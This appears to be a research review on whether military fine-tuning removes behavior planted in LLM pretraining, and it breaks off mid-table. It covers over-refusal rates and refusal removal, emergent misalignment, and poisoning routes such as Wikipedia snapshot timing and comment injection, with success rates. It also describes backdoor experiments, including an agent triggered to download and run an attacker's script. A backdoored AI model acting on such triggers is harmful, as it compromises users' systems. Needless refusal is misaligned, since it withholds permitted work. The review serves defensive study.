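Defense-tuned models differ from the general commercial models on GenAI.mil, the platform that the Pentagon opened to its roughly three million personnel in December 2025. Google's Gemini came first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform had 1.7 million users by then, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A few weeks later, more than two million people used it in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

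The Pentagon says ChatGPT Mil brings "a familiar commercial experience" to the platform and is "tailored to warfighter needs". The tailoring could mean retrained weights, or just different settings and features. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's product joined the list of approved tools after months of security testing. All three products have clearance for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Impact levels concern the security of the computing environment that stores and processes the data, so a model could meet Level 5 whatever it had learned in pretraining.

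The distinction between the two kinds of model may be fading. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 officials described early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models". If the military starts to tune the largest commercial models, the question of what fine-tuning can repair will apply to them too.

### The case for building on open weights

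The vendors' best argument is that if an armed force rejects every defense-tuned model, it will probably use a general commercial model on somebody else's servers or use no model at all. Tadross told DefenseScoop that going without is riskier than adopting the technology "in a measured and responsible way".

Local control is the most obvious advantage of a defense-tuned model over a general commercial one. In Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026), Pentagon official Emil Michael recalls that the department's leaders were alarmed at how much they had come to depend on a single AI supplier that might cut off access. A military that holds a model's weights can run it without the supplier's permission or a network connection. Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran who invests in defense startups, argued that a model "85% as capable" that works at the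 front is better than GPT-5 in a data center that troops can't reach.

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, adds that open-weight models have an advantage in maintenance, because any qualified contractor can retune them as conditions change, whereas only the maker of a closed model can change its weights. The Army has paid more for this kind of freedom before. When it bought a new assault aircraft, it turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion lower and chose a company that offered full access to the technical data needed for maintenance.

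CSIS also argues that researchers and government testers can probe open weights directly, and that with more people looking, somebody is more likely to find a vulnerability. This is an advantage over a closed model, but the comparison with open-source software is imperfect. A programmer can read source code line by line and see what it does, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way, so finding a hidden behavior depends on how good the inspection methods are. CSIS also counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, so an open model's training data may still be completely secret.

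Being able to modify a model is most useful against faults that somebody has already identified. CSIS even suggests that, with local hosting, the Pentagon might not need to certify the outside developer. Engineers who demand traceability would rightly object to this more than to anything else in the vendors' case. Local hosting keeps the developer from reading prompts or changing the model later, but it doesn't change what the model learned before the military downloaded it.

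### Refusals and the cost of removing them

Vendors have identified refusals as one fault, and the Pentagon also objects to them. Lawsuit records show that the military asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), EdgeRunner tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 queries written by Army veterans. The veterans considered the queries realistic and common but likely to provoke a refusal. Among the public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most, 67%, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, 1.5%.

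EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of the queries, and gpt-oss-20b, the model it was built from, refused 97.0%. Fine-tuning on 1.6 million military records therefore made almost no difference to the refusal rate. EdgeRunner Medium, built on a Mistral model, refused only 34%, so the choice of base model may matter a great deal.

The company meant the records to add knowledge and kept the learning rate very low. Under those conditions, the refusals, a strong and unwanted behavior, survived nearly intact. This is evidence against assuming that fine-tuning on a large set of clean military examples will remove whatever the developer dislikes. However, refusals differ from a backdoor because OpenAI trained them in deliberately, after pretraining, and they appear across a wide range of topics. A behavior planted in pretraining might be more fragile.

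The veterans chose queries that models were likely to refuse, so the 97% is not a typical refusal rate for military work. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military law and rules of engagement, found that outright refusals were rare and tended to concern serious matters, such as the treatment of detainees or when troops may open fire. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of ARMOR's questions, compared with 26% of EdgeRunner's.

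FitzGerald and colleagues then edited the weights of EdgeRunner 20B directly to suppress refusals. The share of queries it answered rose from 3% to 69.5%. Its average score on military tasks fell by 2%, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell by 13%. Raising the answer rate to 93% lowered military performance by 14% on average. The researchers found no clear pattern in the errors they examined. The edited model's reasoning was as long as before but more often mistaken.

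They conclude that editing is a stopgap and that the lasting solution is to design a military model "from the ground up". By this they mean redoing all of post-training, and perhaps a stage just before it, without the safety data that causes refusals, while keeping other safety behaviors that don't interfere with a mission. So a vendor of defense-tuned models agrees with the safety engineers that light fine-tuning of a commercial model is not enough, although its remedy would not change the original pretraining data.

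### What fine-tuning can damage

Other safeguards were much easier to remove than EdgeRunner's refusals. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost about 20 cents, overrode many of the built-in protections, and the models then complied with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the protections.

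That last finding seems to conflict with EdgeRunner's, where training on harmless military records left refusals almost unchanged. The models were different, and the Stanford experiments are three years old. EdgeRunner's low learning rate may also have helped preserve refusals. The number of examples is a poor guide to how much behavior will change. Ten examples aimed at a behavior changed it more than 1.6 million examples about something else. This is discouraging for a developer worried about a backdoor, because nobody can write examples aimed at a behavior they don't know about.

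Fine-tuning on one subject can also make a model misbehave on others. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave malicious and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Emergent misalignment is researchers' term for broad misbehavior that results from training on a narrow task. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. One explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give the answers in the examples, and then acts like that assistant elsewhere.

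Ordinary defense fine-tuning probably does not have this effect. Texts on military doctrine and humanitarian law do not depict an assistant that deceives its user. Betley and colleagues also found that models trained to accept harmful requests behaved differently from those trained on insecure code, so training a model to refuse less need not make it generally malicious.

A small informal experiment in 2026 came somewhat closer to military uses. It fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on separate datasets of 3,000 examples each. After training on examples that strongly disregarded privacy, the model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time, compared with 0.25% before fine-tuning. Milder privacy examples left the rate at 0.25%, and examples of rash autonomous action produced no misaligned answers. None of the datasets contained doctrine or dealt specifically with weapons. If the result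 carries over to larger models, it is a reason for caution about training a model for mass surveillance, but it is little evidence about the effects of training one on field manuals.

### Poison in the fine-tuning set

In the cases so far, the fine-tuning data has been clean, or at least the developer has chosen its faults. An adversary might also tamper with it. Betley and colleagues showed what this could look like by training a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The model's broader misbehavior also appeared only with the trigger.

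An attacker would first have to get the examples into the set, and defense developers leave some openings. EdgeRunner drew its records from websites as well as military documents. One language model summarized each document, a second wrote questions and answers from it, and a third passed, corrected or rejected them. Such checks should catch an answer that misstates its source, but they are less likely to catch a false statement already in the source or a fault that all the models share. SALUTE's filters scored the defense corpus on usefulness and quality and discarded the lowest-scoring 15%, but a well-written falsehood could score highly on both measures.

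The ten examples in the Stanford experiments were the entire fine-tuning set, so the result doesn't show that ten would have the same effect among a million clean ones. Still, a fine-tuning set is a much smaller target for an attacker than a pretraining corpus, and all its examples bear on how the finished model answers.

The small size of the training sets also helps the defender, because people could read every record. At a minute per record, one person working 2,000 hours a year could read SALUTE's 255,000 question-and-answer pairs in about two years and EdgeRunner's 1.6 million records in about 13. A team could read either set in months. Neither project reports having people read the whole set. SALUTE's human reviewers checked 400 questions from the benchmark, and EdgeRunner's officers vetted the test sets. Models did the quality control on the training data.

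## Measurements of how poisoned text could reach training data

To plant anything in a commercial model, an outsider must first get text they control into the training corpus. Most early poisoning researchers assumed that the attacker could already change the data, and studied what would happen to the model. Others have estimated how many pages an outsider could alter, how much of the altered text a crawler would pick up, and how much would pass the developer's filters. These estimates don't show whether anyone has planted text this way or whether it would still matter after military fine-tuning.

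### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, were the first to demonstrate that an attacker could get poisoned data into training sets, and they did so by two routes. The first is through image collections, which their makers often publish as lists of web addresses and captions, leaving each user to download the images, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. In each of the ten collections they studied, control of at least 0.01% of the images cost no more than $60 a year. The researchers bought a few domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a hostile owner could have poisoned.

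This route matters less for language models, which learn mostly from text that archives distribute as ready-made copies. The second route goes through one of those archives, Wikipedia, which offers developers periodic snapshots instead of letting them crawl its live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures an article before they do, the vandalized version stays in it permanently. The snapshot process is predictable enough for an attacker to edit an article just before it is captured, leaving volunteers too little time to revert the change. Using 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot.

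The 6.5% can be read as a success rate per attempt, so an attacker who wanted 250 altered articles in a snapshot would have to make about 3,800 edits. Wikipedia would probably notice, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker below their estimate. They also chose the best timing in hindsight, which raises the estimate. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

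The researchers calculated the figure from records that end in 2022 and made no edits themselves. They told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested delaying each snapshot so that it includes trusted moderators' corrections. A one-day delay would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%. No such fix exists for the web at large, which has no trusted copies of pages to compare against and no moderator responsible for all of it.

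### From a comment box to a training corpus

Wikipedia is also a very small part of a modern corpus. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus used to train Olmo 3, while 97% of the available documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how easily an outsider could get text into the Common Crawl portion by posting comments on other people's pages.

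They split the problem into three conditions: the page must have a comment system, the comment must survive when software reduces the page to plain text, and the page must then pass the developer's filters. They found comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent crawl. They simulated the other two conditions by replacing real comments in the crawled copies with planted question-and-answer text, about 37 words long on average, and putting the pages through the same kind of processing that produced Dolma 3. The planted text survived the reduction to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived passed the filters.

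The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus is the product of the three:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get n documents through, an attacker has to attempt n divided by that probability. In an experiment described in the next section, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many through, an attacker would have to attempt about 190,000 pages. The table shows what happens to those pages at each stage, with the filtering split into its three parts.

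| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages attempted | | 190,000 |
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

(The introduction to the paper gives the probability as 0.15%, which would lower the total to about 167,000 pages.)

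Most of the 190,000 attempts fail at the first stage because the page has nowhere to comment. An attacker could skip those pages and post closer to 6,500 comments, a small task for automated software. In this respect, the 190,000 figure makes the attack look harder than it is.

In other respects the estimate favors the attacker. It counts every page with a comment system as open, but in a larger tally of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429 let people post without an account. If the attacker could post only without an account, the number of pages to attempt would rise above 800,000. Graf and colleagues never posted to a real site, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how many comments a spam filter or moderator would have stopped. Because their sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already collected, the calculation also leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns to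 a page after the comment goes up. Finally, the calculation covers only one set of filters, and the leading laboratories' filters are secret and could be stricter or looser.

The simulation gives stronger evidence about what the filters miss. Pages with planted comments passed almost as often as similar pages with natural comments (5.5% against 7.2%). The filters score whole documents, so a respectable article helps a planted comment beneath it pass. Even a comment denying that gravity exists in Australia passed easily. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds to help them pass, the survival rate did not increase significantly, perhaps because the rest of the page mattered more than the comment's wording.

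Developers could deal with much of this by removing comment sections before they extract the text. They would lose some useful discussion, but removing comments takes less work than checking facts.

### Advertisements and rewriting

In the same analysis, Graf and colleagues ruled out advertising as another route, although anyone with money can use it to put words on thousands of sites. Sites usually load advertisements with a script after the page has arrived, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, the researchers found no text advertisements, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside sealed frames whose contents do not become part of the page's text. The little text they did find came from the advertising platform or stray code,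 and none came from an advertiser.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed every filter, then had a model paraphrase the pages. Text meant to make a model produce gibberish survived in 1.2% of cases, and text meant to make it repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. The third kind paired a trigger with an unsafe answer. The content of the answer survived in 70% of cases, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. The fourth kind, a plain claim that one company's product is better than another's, survived in 65.3% of cases.

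Rewriting seems to work against odd strings of characters but poorly against ordinary assertions, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text and drops the odd strings. A backdoor triggered by a theme or a situation might survive better than the backdoors tested, since a paraphrase would preserve that trigger too, but the experiment didn't include one. For a defense-tuned model, rewriting would offer some protection against a crude backdoor and much less against a slanted belief, such as one about who started a border war.

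### State media already in the corpora

Governments have put large amounts of text on the web for their own reasons, and some of it has certainly reached training data. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a widely used open corpus, for pages from state media outlets. These made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but the share of them from outlets whose editorial line the state controls had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. Part of the rise reflects a change in how the researchers' source classified American government broadcasters, though with older labels the share still rose from 33% to 82%. The recent jump did not require anyone to plant text, since it came mainly because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers and controlled outlets mostly did not.

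State media supplied a much larger share of the pages in smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. Intelligence work often involves languages like these, and a developer will have few other sources to dilute what the state publishes.

Counting by website misses text that other sites have copied. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of another open corpus with news that the Chinese Communist Party had scripted or selected. It found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Only 12% of those documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would have kept most of the matching documents.

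Waight and colleagues also tested commercial models, whose training data is secret. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive phrases from this material, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. That is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data. In a separate experiment, they gave Llama 2 extra pretraining on scripted Chinese news, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. But the articles came all together at the end of pretraining, and Banaei and colleagues found that late documents leave much stronger traces than early ones, so the same articles scattered through trillions of tokens could have a weaker effect.

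Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been an unintentional side effect of text written for human readers. If so, it isn't data poisoning in the sense used here, but a model trained on the text may still acquire the slant.

### The Pravda network

The clearest candidate for deliberate poisoning is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was probably aimed at language models more than at people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group that investigates online influence campaigns,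 calls that purpose almost certain. It reports that the network's pages appear in Common Crawl and that there are signs models have absorbed some of them. DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites, which gives the material a second way into a corpus.

At least one developer has found such material in its own data. The Latvian company Tilde blocked websites known for Russian propaganda but still found plenty of it in the remaining data (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). Tilde then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those about geopolitics, war, history and LGBT issues, about 5% of the total. Bergmanis and colleagues say some contamination probably remains. A company building a military model could hardly copy this method, because its customers want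 the model to understand war and geopolitics.

It is much less clear whether Pravda has changed what chatbots say. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in a Harvard journal, criticizes that report for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. In the study's own test, chatbots repeated the claims far less often, and the study attributes the cases it did find to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. Almost every answer that cited Pravda was to a question about a detail only Pravda had covered. The test was small, with 13 questions asked on a single day.

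Later audits have produced very different numbers. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked specifically for data voids. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a study by the British think tank Demos, which examined claims spread by a Russian front organization. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), written for a NATO-accredited research center in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies asked AI search assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election.

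| Audit | Answers tested | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 416 | Known false claims, some very obscure | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited Pravda |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | 3,000 | Claims from one sanctioned organization | About 1 in 6 supported the claim; 52% refuted it |
| GDI | 256 | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |
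| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | The 2026 Latvian election | 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, against 4.0% in Latvian |

These results conflict less than they seem to. An answer can cite a source without endorsing it, and the Latvian answers were generally factual even when their sources were poor. The results also depend heavily on which questions are asked. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found that questions slanted toward Russia were more likely to bring up Russian state sources. An audit that targets data voids will also find more bad answers than one that uses everyday questions.

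The data-void and grooming explanations are compatible, though they are sometimes treated as alternatives. A campaign that publishes millions of articles can fill a void on purpose, or invent a topic nobody else has written about. Evidence from Latvia gives a better reason to doubt the grooming theory. Pravda accounted for only 1% of hostile citations there, and most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions. Exposure also did not increase before the election, which it might have done if someone had been coordinating a campaign around it.

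This evidence mostly concerns retrieval, which is its main weakness when applied to defense-tuned models. A chatbot with web search fetches pages when the user asks a question and adds them to its input, so it can repeat a Pravda article published that morning that was never in its training data. A model on a classified network without web search could repeat only what it had learned in training or what the military had given it. To separate the effects of retrieval and training, an auditor would have to ask the same questions with search turned off and compare models trained before and after the campaign began.

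### Is there a known case of a hostile backdoor?

A slanted answer about Ukraine is very different from a hidden behavior that a trigger activates. None of the studies and audits described here reports that a hostile party planted a backdoor in the pretraining data of a deployed frontier model. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on any web-scale dataset.

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and gives four prominent cases. The first is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016 by talking to it. The second is the work on Wikipedia and image datasets, in which the researchers altered nothing that anyone else would download. The third is a research study of a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The fourth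 is the Pravda network, which is real and hostile but spreads claims and has no known trigger. The cases support Hershkovitz's broader point that people try to manipulate what AI systems learn from, but none is a pretraining backdoor in a deployed frontier model.

This is reassuring only to the extent that people have been able to look for attacks. Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks on two image collections. For one, they had the original images, so they could check for domains whose owner and images had both changed. They found one, and its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. In the other collection, more than 170 million images had changed since its release, and the researchers could inspect only a sample of the domains, none of which looked malicious. Outsiders can't run even this partial check on a commercial language model, because they have neither its training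 corpus nor an earlier copy to compare it with.

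## Experiments that poison pretraining and then fine-tune on clean data

The most direct way to find out whether fine-tuning removes planted behavior is to plant some during pretraining, fine-tune the model on clean data, and then test whether the trigger still works. Few research groups have done this, because almost every variation requires pretraining another model, and those that have could afford only small models. They also planted different behaviors and measured them in different ways. But several of those behaviors persisted after clean fine-tuning, so a developer can't assume that it will remove them.

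### Which behaviors survive?

Zhang and colleagues were the first to poison pretraining data and then fine-tune the models on clean data. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from the open corpus Dolma. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and was placed at random positions. They then trained every model with SFT and DPO on clean public datasets meant to make it helpful and safe. The researchers planted four behaviors, each in a separate set of models.

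In the denial-of-service attack, a trigger makes the model produce gibberish. After SFT and DPO, the trigger still worked on up to 100% of prompts, and without it the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. In the context-extraction attack, a trigger makes the model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. This attack also persisted, and poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handwritten attack. Slanted beliefs persisted as well, with the fine-tuned models favoring the planted side in comparisons of both products and facts.

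The jailbreak did not persist. Its trigger was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests, but poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often than clean ones. The trigger did often make the answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor, though they also suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn to write coherent harmful answers.

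If safety training did overwrite the planted behavior, it probably did so because safety data contains many harmful requests paired with safe responses. These examples correct the behavior directly, even though they never include the trigger. A side experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fits this explanation. They resumed pretraining of the open model Pythia 6.9B with poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They then fine-tuned it on up to 2,000 examples in which the assistant answers German questions in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through general instruction tuning.

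The people who chose those examples knew that unwanted German was the problem. A developer who suspects a particular kind of misbehavior could similarly target it without knowing the trigger, for example by training an agent never to run unfamiliar scripts.

Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a planted preference even when the data doesn't target it. Graf and colleagues, who estimated how much comment poison would reach a corpus, also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poison that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a passage favoring the chosen company than to the same passage with the names swapped. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, it raised this rate by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest pretrained models. After SFT on clean chat and safety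 data, the increase was 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. Because the preference needs no trigger, it can affect ordinary conversation, so training on ordinary chat data may partly correct it.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) used poisoned data to teach models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters a secret reply to a secret prompt, though neither appeared anywhere in the corpus. Their purpose was benign, since a publisher could use such a secret to show that a company had trained on its data. Poison made up 0.003% of the tokens. The researchers measured what share of the reply's five tokens were among the model's 20 most likely choices. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 20%, 80% and 100%, and further training on a billion tokens of clean text changed none of them.

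That measure is coarse, since a token could drop from first place to twentieth without changing the score. The clean text also came from the same sources as the pretraining corpus, so the experiment did not test instruction tuning, and Bouaziz and colleagues leave post-training to future work. Their result matters most to anyone planning to vet a corpus by searching it for suspicious triggers or replies, because such a search would find neither. A quality filter could still have caught the poison, which they did not try to disguise.

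### A backdoor in an agent

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot that produces gibberish, because it runs commands and uses other software. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time, even long after the model's release.

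The experiment used models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, pretrained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1% of the data. The models were then trained on clean data in three stages. SFT used about 144,000 examples of terminal commands, general assistance and safe answers. DPO used about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and RLVR used 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. In this design, the attacker can add text to the pretraining corpus but knows nothing about the later training.

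The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was a kind of file path that could already exist on the target's computer, so the attacker would not need to reach that computer.

Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers from the agent for each of about 1,000 test prompts with a trigger. Their main measure is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contains the malicious command. The single-attempt rate is the share of all answers that contain it. After all three clean stages, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once for 92.7% of prompts, and in 50.9% of single attempts, when the trigger was the file path. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 1.8%.

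Comparing the two measures also shows that the successes were concentrated on a small share of prompts. If every answer had the same independent 1.8% chance of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be 1 − (1 − 0.018)³², or about 44%. That is about four times the 10.5% that the researchers observed. The rare string failed all 32 times on nearly 90% of prompts, and on the rest about one answer in six contained the command.

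Which figure matters depends on the attacker's goal. Hu and colleagues argue for the 32-attempt measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker is trying to break into a large network. If the attacker needs one particular agent to fail at one particular moment, the relevant figure is the single-attempt rate, which for the file path is still about half.

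Clean SFT strengthened the file-path backdoor, and DPO and RLVR barely changed it. The average success rate within 32 attempts was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RLVR. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives its tasks. Clean SFT taught the model that format, and the planted behavior then appeared more often. A developer who tested the base model, found little sign of the backdoor, and then fine-tuned the model could therefore end up with a more dangerous one.

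Ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and performed about as well as the clean model on command-line tasks at the end of training. After post-training, no poisoned model produced the malicious command in response to 300 ordinary command-line requests. Clean models never produced it, even with the trigger.

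The difference between the two triggers is harder to interpret. The researchers tested the file path in requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is fairly natural. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, after removing requests to download or install anything. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers. The controls they describe include the unrelated tasks without the rare string, but not the setup requests without the special path, so it isn't clear how much of the 92.7% depends on the path.

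The results above came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact. Imitation conversations that showed an agent following the rule were much less effective. After all the clean training, attacks on the 4-billion-parameter model poisoned with these conversations succeeded within 32 attempts 3.2% of the time with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. Zhang and colleagues used imitation conversations for all four of their attacks, so the failure of their jailbreak may be weak evidence about what a better-designed one would do.

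### How much poison does it take?

Souly and colleagues ran the largest pretraining experiments on this question, training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, and the rest on half or twice as many. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish at a trigger. The backdoor's success seemed to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. With 250 documents it worked at every model size, and with 100 it didn't. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter was 0.0035% of the corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one.

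This suggests that a huge corpus will not dilute the poison. However, Souly and colleagues tested the 250-document backdoor only before fine-tuning, and they write that they have not assessed whether it would survive realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite the work as showing that such behavior survives SFT and DPO. In Souly and colleagues' paper, only the German experiment applied post-training after poisoned pretraining, and the backdoor almost disappeared.

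A backdoor that makes the model output gibberish could plausibly survive fine-tuning with an amount of poison similar to that in the 250 documents. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the poison to 0.001% of the corpus, their denial-of-service backdoor still clearly persisted through SFT and DPO. That amount was a million tokens, a little more than twice what the 250 documents contained.

Making an agent run a command seems to take many more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues did five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, and the success rate after the clean stages was 0.0% in each. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. The main experiments, which gave the 92.7% figure, used about 500,000 documents.

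Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker posting comments on web pages would have to try about 760 pages for each document that gets through. At that rate, 2,500 documents take 1.9 million pages and 500,000 take 380 million. Even an attacker who skipped pages with nowhere to comment would have to post about 13 million comments to get 500,000 documents through. A government could perhaps manage that, but it would be difficult to keep secret.

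Real corpora are also much larger than 100 billion tokens. If the effect after fine-tuning depends on the number of poisoned documents, 500,000 might be enough for a corpus of any size. If it depends on their share of the corpus, an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 78 million documents of the same length, which is more than 150 times as many. Souly and colleagues give good evidence that the number matters rather than the share for simple behaviors in pretrained models, but nobody has shown that this holds for an agent's actions after clean training.

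The table sets out the main experiments. Percentages in the poison column are shares of the pretraining tokens.

| Study | Model sizes | Pretraining corpus | Poison | Later clean training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604M to 7B | 100B tokens of Dolma | 0.1%; as little as 0.0001% for gibberish | SFT, DPO | Gibberish, leaked prompts, unsafe answers or slanted comparisons | Three of four behaviors persisted; gibberish persisted at 0.001%; the jailbreak did not persist |
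| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 600M to 13B | 6B to 260B tokens | 100, 250 or 500 documents | None | How improbable the text becomes after the trigger | 250 documents worked at every size; 100 did not |
| Souly and colleagues, German | 6.9B | Pythia's own, resumed partway | Poisoned batches | SFT aimed at German replies, with or without instruction tuning first | Share of triggered answers that switch language | Fell almost to 0% |
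| Hu and colleagues | 0.6B to 4B | 100B tokens of FineWeb | 0.1% in the main runs | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Malicious command within 32 attempts; in a single attempt | At 4B, 92.7% and 50.9% for the file path; 10.5% and 1.8% for the rare string |
| Graf and colleagues | 65M to 1.3B | About 40 tokens per parameter from Dolma 3 | 0.001% to 0.1% | SFT | Rise in preference for the chosen company | At 0.1%, from 18.6 points to 7.4 at 65M, and from 19.0 to 2.6 at 1.3B |
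| Bouaziz and colleagues | 135M to 1.4B | 5B to 10B tokens | 0.003% | 1B tokens of similar text | Tokens of the secret reply among the 20 likeliest | Unchanged at 20%, 80% and 100% by size |

### Do larger models keep more of it?

Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor was stronger in larger models after the clean stages. The next table gives averages over three training runs that differed only in their random starting points, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

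| Trigger | Model size | Within 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
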